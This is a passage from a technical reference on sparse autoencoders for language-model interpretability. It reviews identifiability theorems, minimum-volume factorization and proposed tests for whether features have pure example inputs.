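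A feature that always implies another has a co-occurrence rate of 1, so "short" and "starts with S" violate the theorem's co-occurrence condition. A dictionary that has absorbed "starts with S" into "short" avoids the co-occurrence. But if the two features have perpendicular directions and equal strengths, the dictionary's direction for "short" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "starts with S", which violates the condition that directions be nearly perpendicular. The theorem covers neither description, so it can't be used to decide which is right.

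Subtracting the overall average activation partly corrects for dense features that are independent of feature i, as it does when averaging top examples. For example, 105 such features, each active on 10% of inputs with the same strength as feature i, would lower the average's cosine similarity with v_i to about 0.7. They would have no effect after the subtraction.

So dependence is a more serious problem for averaging than density is. But the subtraction doesn't make the theorem apply, because the proof relies on nonnegative weights and the subtraction makes some of them negative. The subtraction also leaves most of a parent feature in place.

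### Features that sometimes occur apart

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give a theorem with a much weaker condition on co-occurrence. It concerns two SAEs trained on the same distribution of activations, and allows strengths to be negative. The two agree on both directions and strengths, apart from order, sign and a small error, under four conditions:

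- Both SAEs rebuild almost every activation with an error of at most ε.
- Two random inputs have some chance of sharing feature i and no other feature. For every pair i and j, there is also some chance that one input contains i, the other contains j, and they share nothing.
- For each set of active latents, the strengths vary freely enough to fill a region with positive volume.
- For the latents active on either of two inputs, rebuilding roughly preserves length: (1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Vh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖².

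The disagreement goes to zero as ε goes to zero, with δ and the data held fixed. The classical version of the length condition must hold for every combination of k latents, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues need it to hold only for combinations that arise from the data.

Under these conditions, two features can occur together 99.9% of the time, as long as they sometimes occur apart. Two inputs that share only feature i correspond to the two planes that meet in a line. A feature can also be dense, as long as it is sometimes absent in the right combinations.

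A strict parent still causes failure, because any two inputs that share "short" also share "starts with S". A signed quantity such as position also causes failure. If one signed latent represents it, that latent is active on almost every input, so two inputs can't share only "Tuesday". If two opposite latents represent it, equal strengths on both add up to zero. This violates the length condition when position is positive on one input and negative on the other.

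Agreement between two SAEs also doesn't prove that they found the network's features, since both could learn the same wrong dictionary. Even two SAEs with the same dictionary could disagree about which inputs are pure. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which two encoders can rebuild the data equally well but activate different latents on some inputs.

They tested several kinds of SAE on artificial data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions and exactly 40 active features per input. With the most elaborate kind, which refines its scores over five steps, matched directions from different training runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.999. The average for ordinary TopK SAEs was 0.606, but the negative strengths in the data put them at a disadvantage.

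On activations from Pythia-160M, the elaborate version was the least consistent of the four types, at 0.797. A simpler SAE with signed scores was the most consistent, at 0.873. The elaborate version had the lowest error of the four, but its squared error on activations of length 1 was still 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data, so it is much further from meeting the low-error condition on the language model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that difficulties in training explain its poor consistency.

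### Data that surround a sphere

Another approach, *minimum-volume factorization*, doesn't require a small number of active features. With three features whose strengths add up to 1, every input is a point in a triangle whose corners are the features. Separability requires an input at each corner. The *sufficiently scattered condition* requires only that the convex hull of the inputs contain the largest circle that fits in the triangle. This circle touches each side at its midpoint but doesn't reach the corners.

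Six inputs are enough to meet the condition if they mix the three features in pairs, with one input for each way of choosing a feature to make up 75% and another to make up 25%. These inputs are the vertices of a hexagon, which is the triangle with its three corners cut off, and the circle fits inside it. If the mixtures are 60% and 40% instead, the cuts are deeper and pass through the circle, so the condition fails.

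Many triangles contain the hexagon, and the method returns the one with the smallest area. The condition guarantees that this is the true triangle. Without the condition, the method can return mixtures instead of features. For example, if each input is an equal mixture of two features, the three possible inputs form a triangle with a quarter of the true triangle's area, and the method would return those inputs as the features.

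With n features, the triangle becomes a *simplex*, a shape with n corners, and the circle becomes a sphere. Toward each corner, the sphere extends to the point where that corner's feature has a share of 2/n, so every feature must reach at least this share on some input. This minimum is 67% with three features but only 0.4% with 512, so the condition can hold for data that are very far from pure. Barbarino and colleagues add that each feature must be absent from at least n − 1 inputs. A dense feature can meet this requirement, but not if it is active on every input.

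Not every version of the method requires the strengths on each input to add up to 1. According to Barbarino and colleagues, one can instead fix the total of each feature's strengths over all inputs. That is only a choice of units, so it doesn't require knowing the total strength of an activation.

Noise is a greater difficulty, because under the sufficiently scattered condition alone, even the smallest amount can lead to a completely different solution. Barbarino and colleagues prove a guarantee for noisy data under a stronger condition, in which the inputs surround the part of a larger sphere that lies inside the simplex. Other things being equal, their general limit on the noise falls as n^(−9/2), where n is the number of features, so doubling n makes the limit about 23 times smaller. When the data are close to separable, the limit falls as n^(−3/2), so doubling n makes it only about 2.8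 times smaller.

These results don't extend to dictionaries with more feature directions than dimensions (n > d), because they require linearly independent directions. The method calculates the volume from the determinant of VᵀV, which is zero for every such dictionary, so minimizing the volume can't select the right one. *BLISS* (2026) describes a related condition for sparse dictionary learning, with a hypercube in place of the simplex, but it also requires independent directions.

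### When sparse autoencoders fail

The theorems so far mostly concern which features the data determine, but an SAE may still fail to find those features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes SAEs that have no biases and are trained only to reconstruct activations. In the paper's model, each feature is independent of the others and absent with probability S.

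They conclude that the true directions give an optimal SAE when the features' directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The SAE's scores can still be wrong. For example, take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The weakest feature gets the highest score, and the third appears inactive. However, no method could recover the correct strengths from this activation alone, because the two opposite features mostly cancel.

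The conclusion about optimal directions also seems too broad. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, an SAE with four latents along the two axes and their opposites reconstructs every activation exactly. An SAE with the true directions makes errors when several features are active, so training only for reconstruction can favor a wrong dictionary. Limiting the number of active latents can reverse this, because many pure inputs need two latents in the axis dictionary but only one in the true dictionary.

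Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit as S, the probability that a feature is inactive, approaches 1. In that limit, almost every input that contains any feature is pure, meaning it contains only one. For 99% of such inputs to be pure, the average number of active features per input must be about 0.02, so about 98% of inputs would contain no feature. With 100,000 features, each would be active on average in one input in 5 million. This condition requires a far larger share of the inputs that contain features to be pure than separability does, since separability requires only one pure input per feature.

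The recovery theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet this requirement, so the theorem covers only mild superposition. Cui and colleagues simulated 200 features in 20 dimensions and found that each latent responded to fewer true features on average as S increased. This supports the general trend but doesn't test the theorem, because at most 40 directions in 20 dimensions can meet its requirement.

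Chen and colleagues' successful simulations don't contradict these results, because they test whether an SAE finds the directions, while Cui and colleagues also require the correct strengths. The SAEs in the simulations also have biases, which can suppress small overlaps between nearly perpendicular features. Shi and colleagues caution that negative results of this kind hold within particular models and don't show that every trained SAE fails.

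### Comparing the routes

| Route | Main requirement | More features than dimensions? | Effect of dense features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable factorization | A pure input for every feature | Not with SPA; sometimes with SNPA | A feature active on every input rules out pure inputs for all others |
| Sparse separable factorization | A pure input for every feature, and at most k features per input | Yes | Same as above |
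| Theorem of Chen and colleagues | Few features per input, low co-occurrence rates, nearly perpendicular directions | Yes | They exceed the co-occurrence limit |
| Theorem of Nelson and colleagues | Low error, varied combinations and strengths, nearly perpendicular directions on the observed inputs | Yes | Acceptable if sometimes absent, but signed quantities are not |
| Minimum-volume factorization | Inputs that surround the inner sphere | No | Acceptable if absent from enough varied inputs |
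| Recovery result of Cui and colleagues | Almost no input with more than one feature | At most two per dimension | They make mixtures too common |

Every route in the table fails if the features form a strict hierarchy, though this is less obvious for minimum-volume factorization. That method needs some input to contain the child feature without its parent, because its inner sphere touches the side of the simplex where the parent is absent, at a point where all other features have equal shares. A strict hierarchy rules out such an input.

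Rare exceptions to a hierarchy could help some routes. The word "short" can't occur without its first letter, but a network might sometimes activate a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge without activating one for bridges in general. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires only that such inputs have a positive probability, and minimum-volume factorization requires enough of them to surround the sphere. Rare exceptions wouldn't be enough for the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which requires the parent feature to be inactive in more than 99% of the cases where the child is active.

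## How the presence of pure examples could be tested

No published study appears to have counted how often exactly one feature is active in a language model. The plot of active latents per input by Bussmann and colleagues comes closest, but it doesn't give shares. Researchers could do the count with public SAEs, but the result would partly depend on which SAE they chose. They could therefore also compare several SAEs, test the activations without any SAE, or practise on artificial data whose features are known. (Where no source is named, the test designs and calculations in this section are original to this reference.)

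### Counting inputs with one active latent

The count requires an SAE in which the number of active latents can vary between tokens. JumpReLU SAEs allow this, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes SAEs of several sizes for the same place in a model. Replacing a TopK SAE's limit with a fixed threshold also lets the number vary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that this works as well as the original limit only when the threshold leaves fewer latents active than the SAE had in training.

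The test should leave out the marker that opens a text, since its activation is always the same. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found some latents that were active on "I" at the start of short sentences. With "1." in front, several of these latents activated on the "1" instead, so they had been responding to the first position rather than the word. A first word that seems pure should therefore be tested again with other text before it.

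The threshold also affects the count. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) followed the 1,000 most frequent latents in each layer. For a typical latent, 5–11% of its runs of active tokens are followed by a single inactive token before it becomes active again. A barely active latent can fall below the threshold for one token, and that token might then look pure. Researchers should therefore repeat the count at several thresholds, including some below the one the SAE learned. It makes sense to set these relative to the strongest latent on each token, because absolute values aren't comparable between SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that as L0 increases, the learned threshold falls in BatchTopK SAEs but rises in JumpReLU SAEs.

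Even a correct count ignores how much of the activation the one latent explains. A better measure is the share of the squared length that latent i can account for:

share = cos²(x − b, v_i), if the cosine is positive

Everything else counts as impurity, including the SAE's reconstruction error, which may contain features the SAE missed. For example, if x − b has length 10 and the only active latent leaves a remainder of length 6, L0 is 1 but the share is only 64% (1 − 6²/10²).

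Requiring a share of 95% is demanding because it allows at most 5% of the variance to go unexplained. An SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, with 64 active latents per token, leaves 11% unexplained, so only inputs that it reconstructs much better than average could qualify.

The formula uses the latent's direction rather than its score because some SAEs underestimate strengths. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) refitted the strengths of an SAE trained with a penalty on total strength, and the refitted strengths were 22.5% higher on average. If the formula used the score, even a perfectly pure input would get a share of only about 97% with such an SAE.

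Researchers should report, for each layer, how many latents have at least one input with a share above 90%, 95% and 99%. The total number of pure inputs is less useful, since a few common features could account for all of them. They should also report the shares with and without the dense latents. If the shares are low only when dense latents are included, rarer features may still occur without each other.

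Comparing the data with a shuffled version would show whether some inputs have unusually few active features. Shuffling each latent's scores across the tokens separately preserves the latent's frequency but makes it independent of the other latents. If the real data have many more inputs with one active latent than the shuffled data, such inputs exist, and the counting argument underestimates how many inputs activate only one feature.

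If almost no input except the opening marker reaches 95% in any layer, this would favour the view that no input is pure. If most latents, including rare ones, have inputs above 95%, this would support the near-pure view. But a low result could also come from a poor SAE, and a high result could come from latents that have absorbed their parent features. Checking for absorption requires probes and interventions like those Chanin and colleagues used on "short".

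### Checking whether other dictionaries agree

If purity is a property of the network rather than the SAE, the same inputs should count as pure under SAEs of other sizes, types and random seeds. The latents themselves often differ between SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

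Gerasimov and colleagues measured how this depends on the type of SAE. They counted a latent as returning in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The table gives their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents that return in at least 95% of runs | Latents that return in at most 5% |
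|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

These figures describe dictionaries, but testing purity requires a measure of individual inputs. *SharedSAE* (2026) comes closer by comparing models on each token. It uses one dictionary for four language models and counts the latents that all four models' encoders place among their 128 strongest for that token. To test purity, one could run the same tokens through several SAEs and, for each pair of SAEs, divide the number of inputs that are near-pure in both by the number that are near-pure in at least one. If each SAE's near-pure inputs were a random 0.1% of all inputs, this overlap would be about 0.05%, so even an overlap of a few percent would be far above chance.

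Latents from the two SAEs don't need to be matched in a separate step. If the strongest latent in each SAE has a share of at least 95% on the same input, and both SAEs use the same b, then each latent's direction is within 12.9 degrees of the activation. The two directions are therefore at most 25.8 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. This is stricter than the usual threshold of 0.7, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) applies to both encoder and decoder directions in its strictest test.

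Two SAEs can still both represent an input with a single latent when its activation contains several features, because any SAE may give a very common activation its own latent. Comparing SAEs with different dictionary sizes would help to detect this. If the number of near-pure inputs keeps growing with the dictionary, the larger SAEs may just be assigning latents to more combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that latents aren't the basic units of a network, and a steady increase would support that.

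The training objective can also make inputs look purer than they are. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trains an SAE to reconstruct activations well at every limit on the number of active latents, from one up. This pushes as much content as possible into the strongest latent, which could raise its share without any change in the network.

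A network with random weights is a good control, because any near-pure inputs in it must come from the text or the SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. If near-pure inputs were as common in the random network as in the trained one, they would be weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

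The comparison can also test whether SAEs need pure examples. Over half of the latents in the table reappear in nearly every run. If these latents have no near-pure inputs, SAEs must be finding the same directions from mixtures. That would favour the third view, although the same error can occur in different runs.

Some features might never be active alone, but might sometimes be the only active feature in a plane they share with others. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, 20 features shared a plane, and SAEs found the plane but not the features. Clustering inputs on which only one of the unstable latents was active recovered some of the 20 feature directions. A feature may therefore be identifiable from inputs where it is the only active one in its plane, even when features outside the plane are active too.

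### Testing for pure inputs without a dictionary

If every feature has a pure input, a small set of inputs generates all the others as nonnegative combinations. This can be tested without an SAE, and researchers have worked out the equivalent test for anchor words. *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models* (Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, begins by examining when such a test is possible.

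The existence of anchor words can be tested only if K topics can produce some data that anchor words cannot explain. Otherwise, a valid test would never reject their existence more often than its permitted error rate. Anchor words can explain all such data when there are only two topics, or when there are as many topics as words.

Suppose that inputs mix two features in proportions ranging from 80:20 to 30:70. No input is pure, but every input is a combination of the two most extreme ones. The data are therefore separable, with those two mixtures as the components, and nobody could tell from the data that pure inputs are missing. With three features, a test is possible, because the data may not be separable in this way. The six mixtures of 75% and 25% from the example of the circle in a triangle form a hexagon, and no three of them generate the other three.

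For the general case, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues use a table P with one row per word and one column per document, and scale each row to sum to one. They prove that K anchor words can explain P exactly if there is a square matrix C with CP = P that meets these conditions:

- All entries of C are nonnegative, and those on the diagonal are at most 1.
- The diagonal entries add up to K.
- No entry is larger than the diagonal entry in its column.

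They also prove the converse. In the simplest case, K words have a 1 on the diagonal of C and serve as anchors, and each row of C gives the weights that rebuild one word from the anchors.

Real word counts are noisy, so the test uses the C that brings CP closest to P and measures the remaining distance. It rejects the hypothesis that anchor words exist if this distance exceeds a critical value, which is computed from documents simulated with a fitted model that has anchor words. In simulations with four topics, the test rejected the hypothesis for every data set without anchor words when there were 10 words, but for only 42% of them when there were 100. It wrongly rejected the hypothesis for at most 5% of data sets with anchor words. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues connect the loss of power to Ding and colleagues' result that large random topic models are usually close to separable.

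They applied the test to transcripts of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy meetings from 1987 to 2006, after splitting each into two parts.

| Part of the meeting | Words | Topics | Distance | Critical value (5% level) | Anchor words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions | 200 | 4 | 0.494 | 0.631 | Not rejected |
| Policy strategy | 150 | 5 | 0.640 | 0.604 | Rejected |

So separability can fail in real text, and a test can detect the failure. But the first result doesn't prove that the discussion of economic conditions has anchor words, because the test may have missed their absence. The second result depends on the number of topics, which the researchers estimated with a method that assumes anchor words.

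To use the test on activations, inputs would replace words, and C would have an entry for every pair of inputs, or 10 billion entries for 100,000 inputs. Choosing the candidates first would take less computation. Phelan and Campbell (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse*, pick anchor words with SPA, then find the nonnegative weights that best rebuild each other word. They assume that anchor words exist without testing for them, but the error left after rebuilding could serve as a test. This method also avoids scaling, which fails when entries can be negative. A critical value would be harder to get for activations because they lack the standard noise model that word counts have.

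Superposition causes the most serious problem. The theorem of Freyaldenhoven and colleagues allows no more topics than words or documents, and they also require linearly independent topics. When there are more features than dimensions, the cone of the candidates can fill the whole space, as with the five directions in a plane. Every activation is then a nonnegative combination of the candidates, whether or not they are pure.

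Even if the candidates (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −1) are all mixtures, the activation (3, −4) is exactly 1.5 times the first plus 5.5 times the third, so the error is zero. The error would also be zero for any other two-dimensional activation, including a random one. A test based on this error therefore has no power, because it can never reject.

In d dimensions, d + 1 suitable candidates are enough to fill the space. If candidates point in random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 4,608 of them have a 50% chance of filling it, and 5,000 have a less than one in 10 million chance of failing to. A test with as many candidates as a typical SAE has latents would therefore probably be useless, although real inputs don't point in random directions.

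Limiting the number of candidates used to fit each activation restores some of the test's power. An exact fit to an arbitrary activation in 2,304 dimensions normally needs about 2,304 candidates, so a very good fit with at most 200 would be informative. With enough candidates to choose from, some of the fit would still be due to chance. One could measure how much by fitting random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations.

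A good fit would show that activations are sparse mixtures, but not that the candidates are pure. To test purity, one could compare real inputs with an equal number of directions learned by an SAE, using the same limit for both. If features have near-pure inputs, the best real inputs should rebuild new activations about as well as the learned directions. If the learned directions do much better, the features probably exist only in mixtures, which would favour the third view. In practice, a good result for the real inputs would be more informative than a poor one, because the best inputs are hard to find among billions and the search might have missed them.

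Even a successful test wouldn't show that each selected input activates only one of the network's features, because inputs that activate two features can also be at corners of the data, as the plural nouns are in the earlier example.

### Switching on one feature at a time

None of these tests can be checked in a language model, because nobody knows its true features. They can be checked on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known directions. For each input, it draws one random number per feature and activates the features whose numbers pass a threshold. Researchers can control how often features are active and, by correlating the numbers, how features depend on each other. They can also add hierarchies and superposition.

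*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores for SAEs trained on such data. One measures how well the latents' directions match the true ones, and the other measures how well each latent's activity matches that of its best-correlated feature. Neither score measures purity. To test a method for counting pure inputs, researchers could add a known number of them to the data, then check how many the count includes and how many mixtures it wrongly includes.

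Mistakes in classifying inputs as pure or mixed matter most if pure inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is pure, and a test identifies 90% of the pure inputs but also labels 1% of the mixtures as pure. Among a million inputs, it would label 90 pure inputs and about 10,000 mixtures as pure, so fewer than 1% of the inputs labeled pure would actually be pure.

Researchers could also use artificial data to test directly whether recovery needs pure inputs. They could train one SAE on data that include pure inputs and another on the same data with those inputs replaced by mixtures, then compare the resulting directions. Chen and colleagues have shown that SAEs can recover features from random mixtures of three features. Repeating this with dependent features and many more of them per input would be a harder and more realistic test of the third view.

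In a toy network, researchers can switch on each feature alone and see how an SAE responds. Bal trained a network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the 10 least important. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each on the network's activations, one that used four latents per input and worked well, and a deliberately weak one that used 13.

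For each of the 22 features, Bal chose the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring its sign, and ran 500 inputs on which only that feature was active. Of the 22 chosen latents, 17 never became active in the weak SAE, compared with two in the good SAE.

The paper's abstract implies that all 17 had met the usual standard for recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but according to its results, only one had. A latent with the wrong direction can be expected to stay inactive. Bal later retrained both SAEs with a reproducible procedure. In the weak one, 18 features met the standard, and three of their latents never became active. The result for the good one was again two of 22. The numbers seem to vary greatly between training runs, since an average of only 11% of features had met the standard in the earlier runs of the weak configuration.

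In the retrained SAEs, opposite pairs of features explain all five silent latents. For example, features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the good SAE has one latent that matches both. That latent is active whenever feature 1 is present but never for feature 8, because the SAE sets negative scores to zero. Feature 8 still counted as recovered, with a cosine similarity of 0.9997, because the matching ignored signs.

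A purity count could go wrong in the same way. If the only latent that matches feature 8 doesn't activate on a pure input for that feature, the SAE has to represent the input with other latents, or not at all. The input might then look like a mixture. Bal's experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because both SAEs fix the number of active latents.

Features also need to activate the same latents in mixtures as they do alone. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this on artificial data made from 70 features by comparing the latents active on a mixture of two features with those active on either feature alone. The two sets largely agreed in sufficiently wide SAEs. In real models, however, adding an adjective switches off many of a noun's latents, so a count that works on artificial data may fail on language.

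If a method for counting pure inputs found those planted in realistic artificial data and rejected nearly all the mixtures, its result for a language model would deserve more weight, whether or not it found any there. If it missed most of the planted inputs, finding none in a language model would be only weak evidence that there are none. These experiments can't show whether language models have pure inputs, because the artificial data contains them by design.

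Bal also audited a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and law. Each concept was tested with eight prompts about it and eight without it. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with the standard lowered to 0.5, and one of those latents was never active on its concept's prompts. But a prompt about astronomy also has grammar, word forms and a position in the text, so an experimenter can present a concept to a language model, but not by itself.
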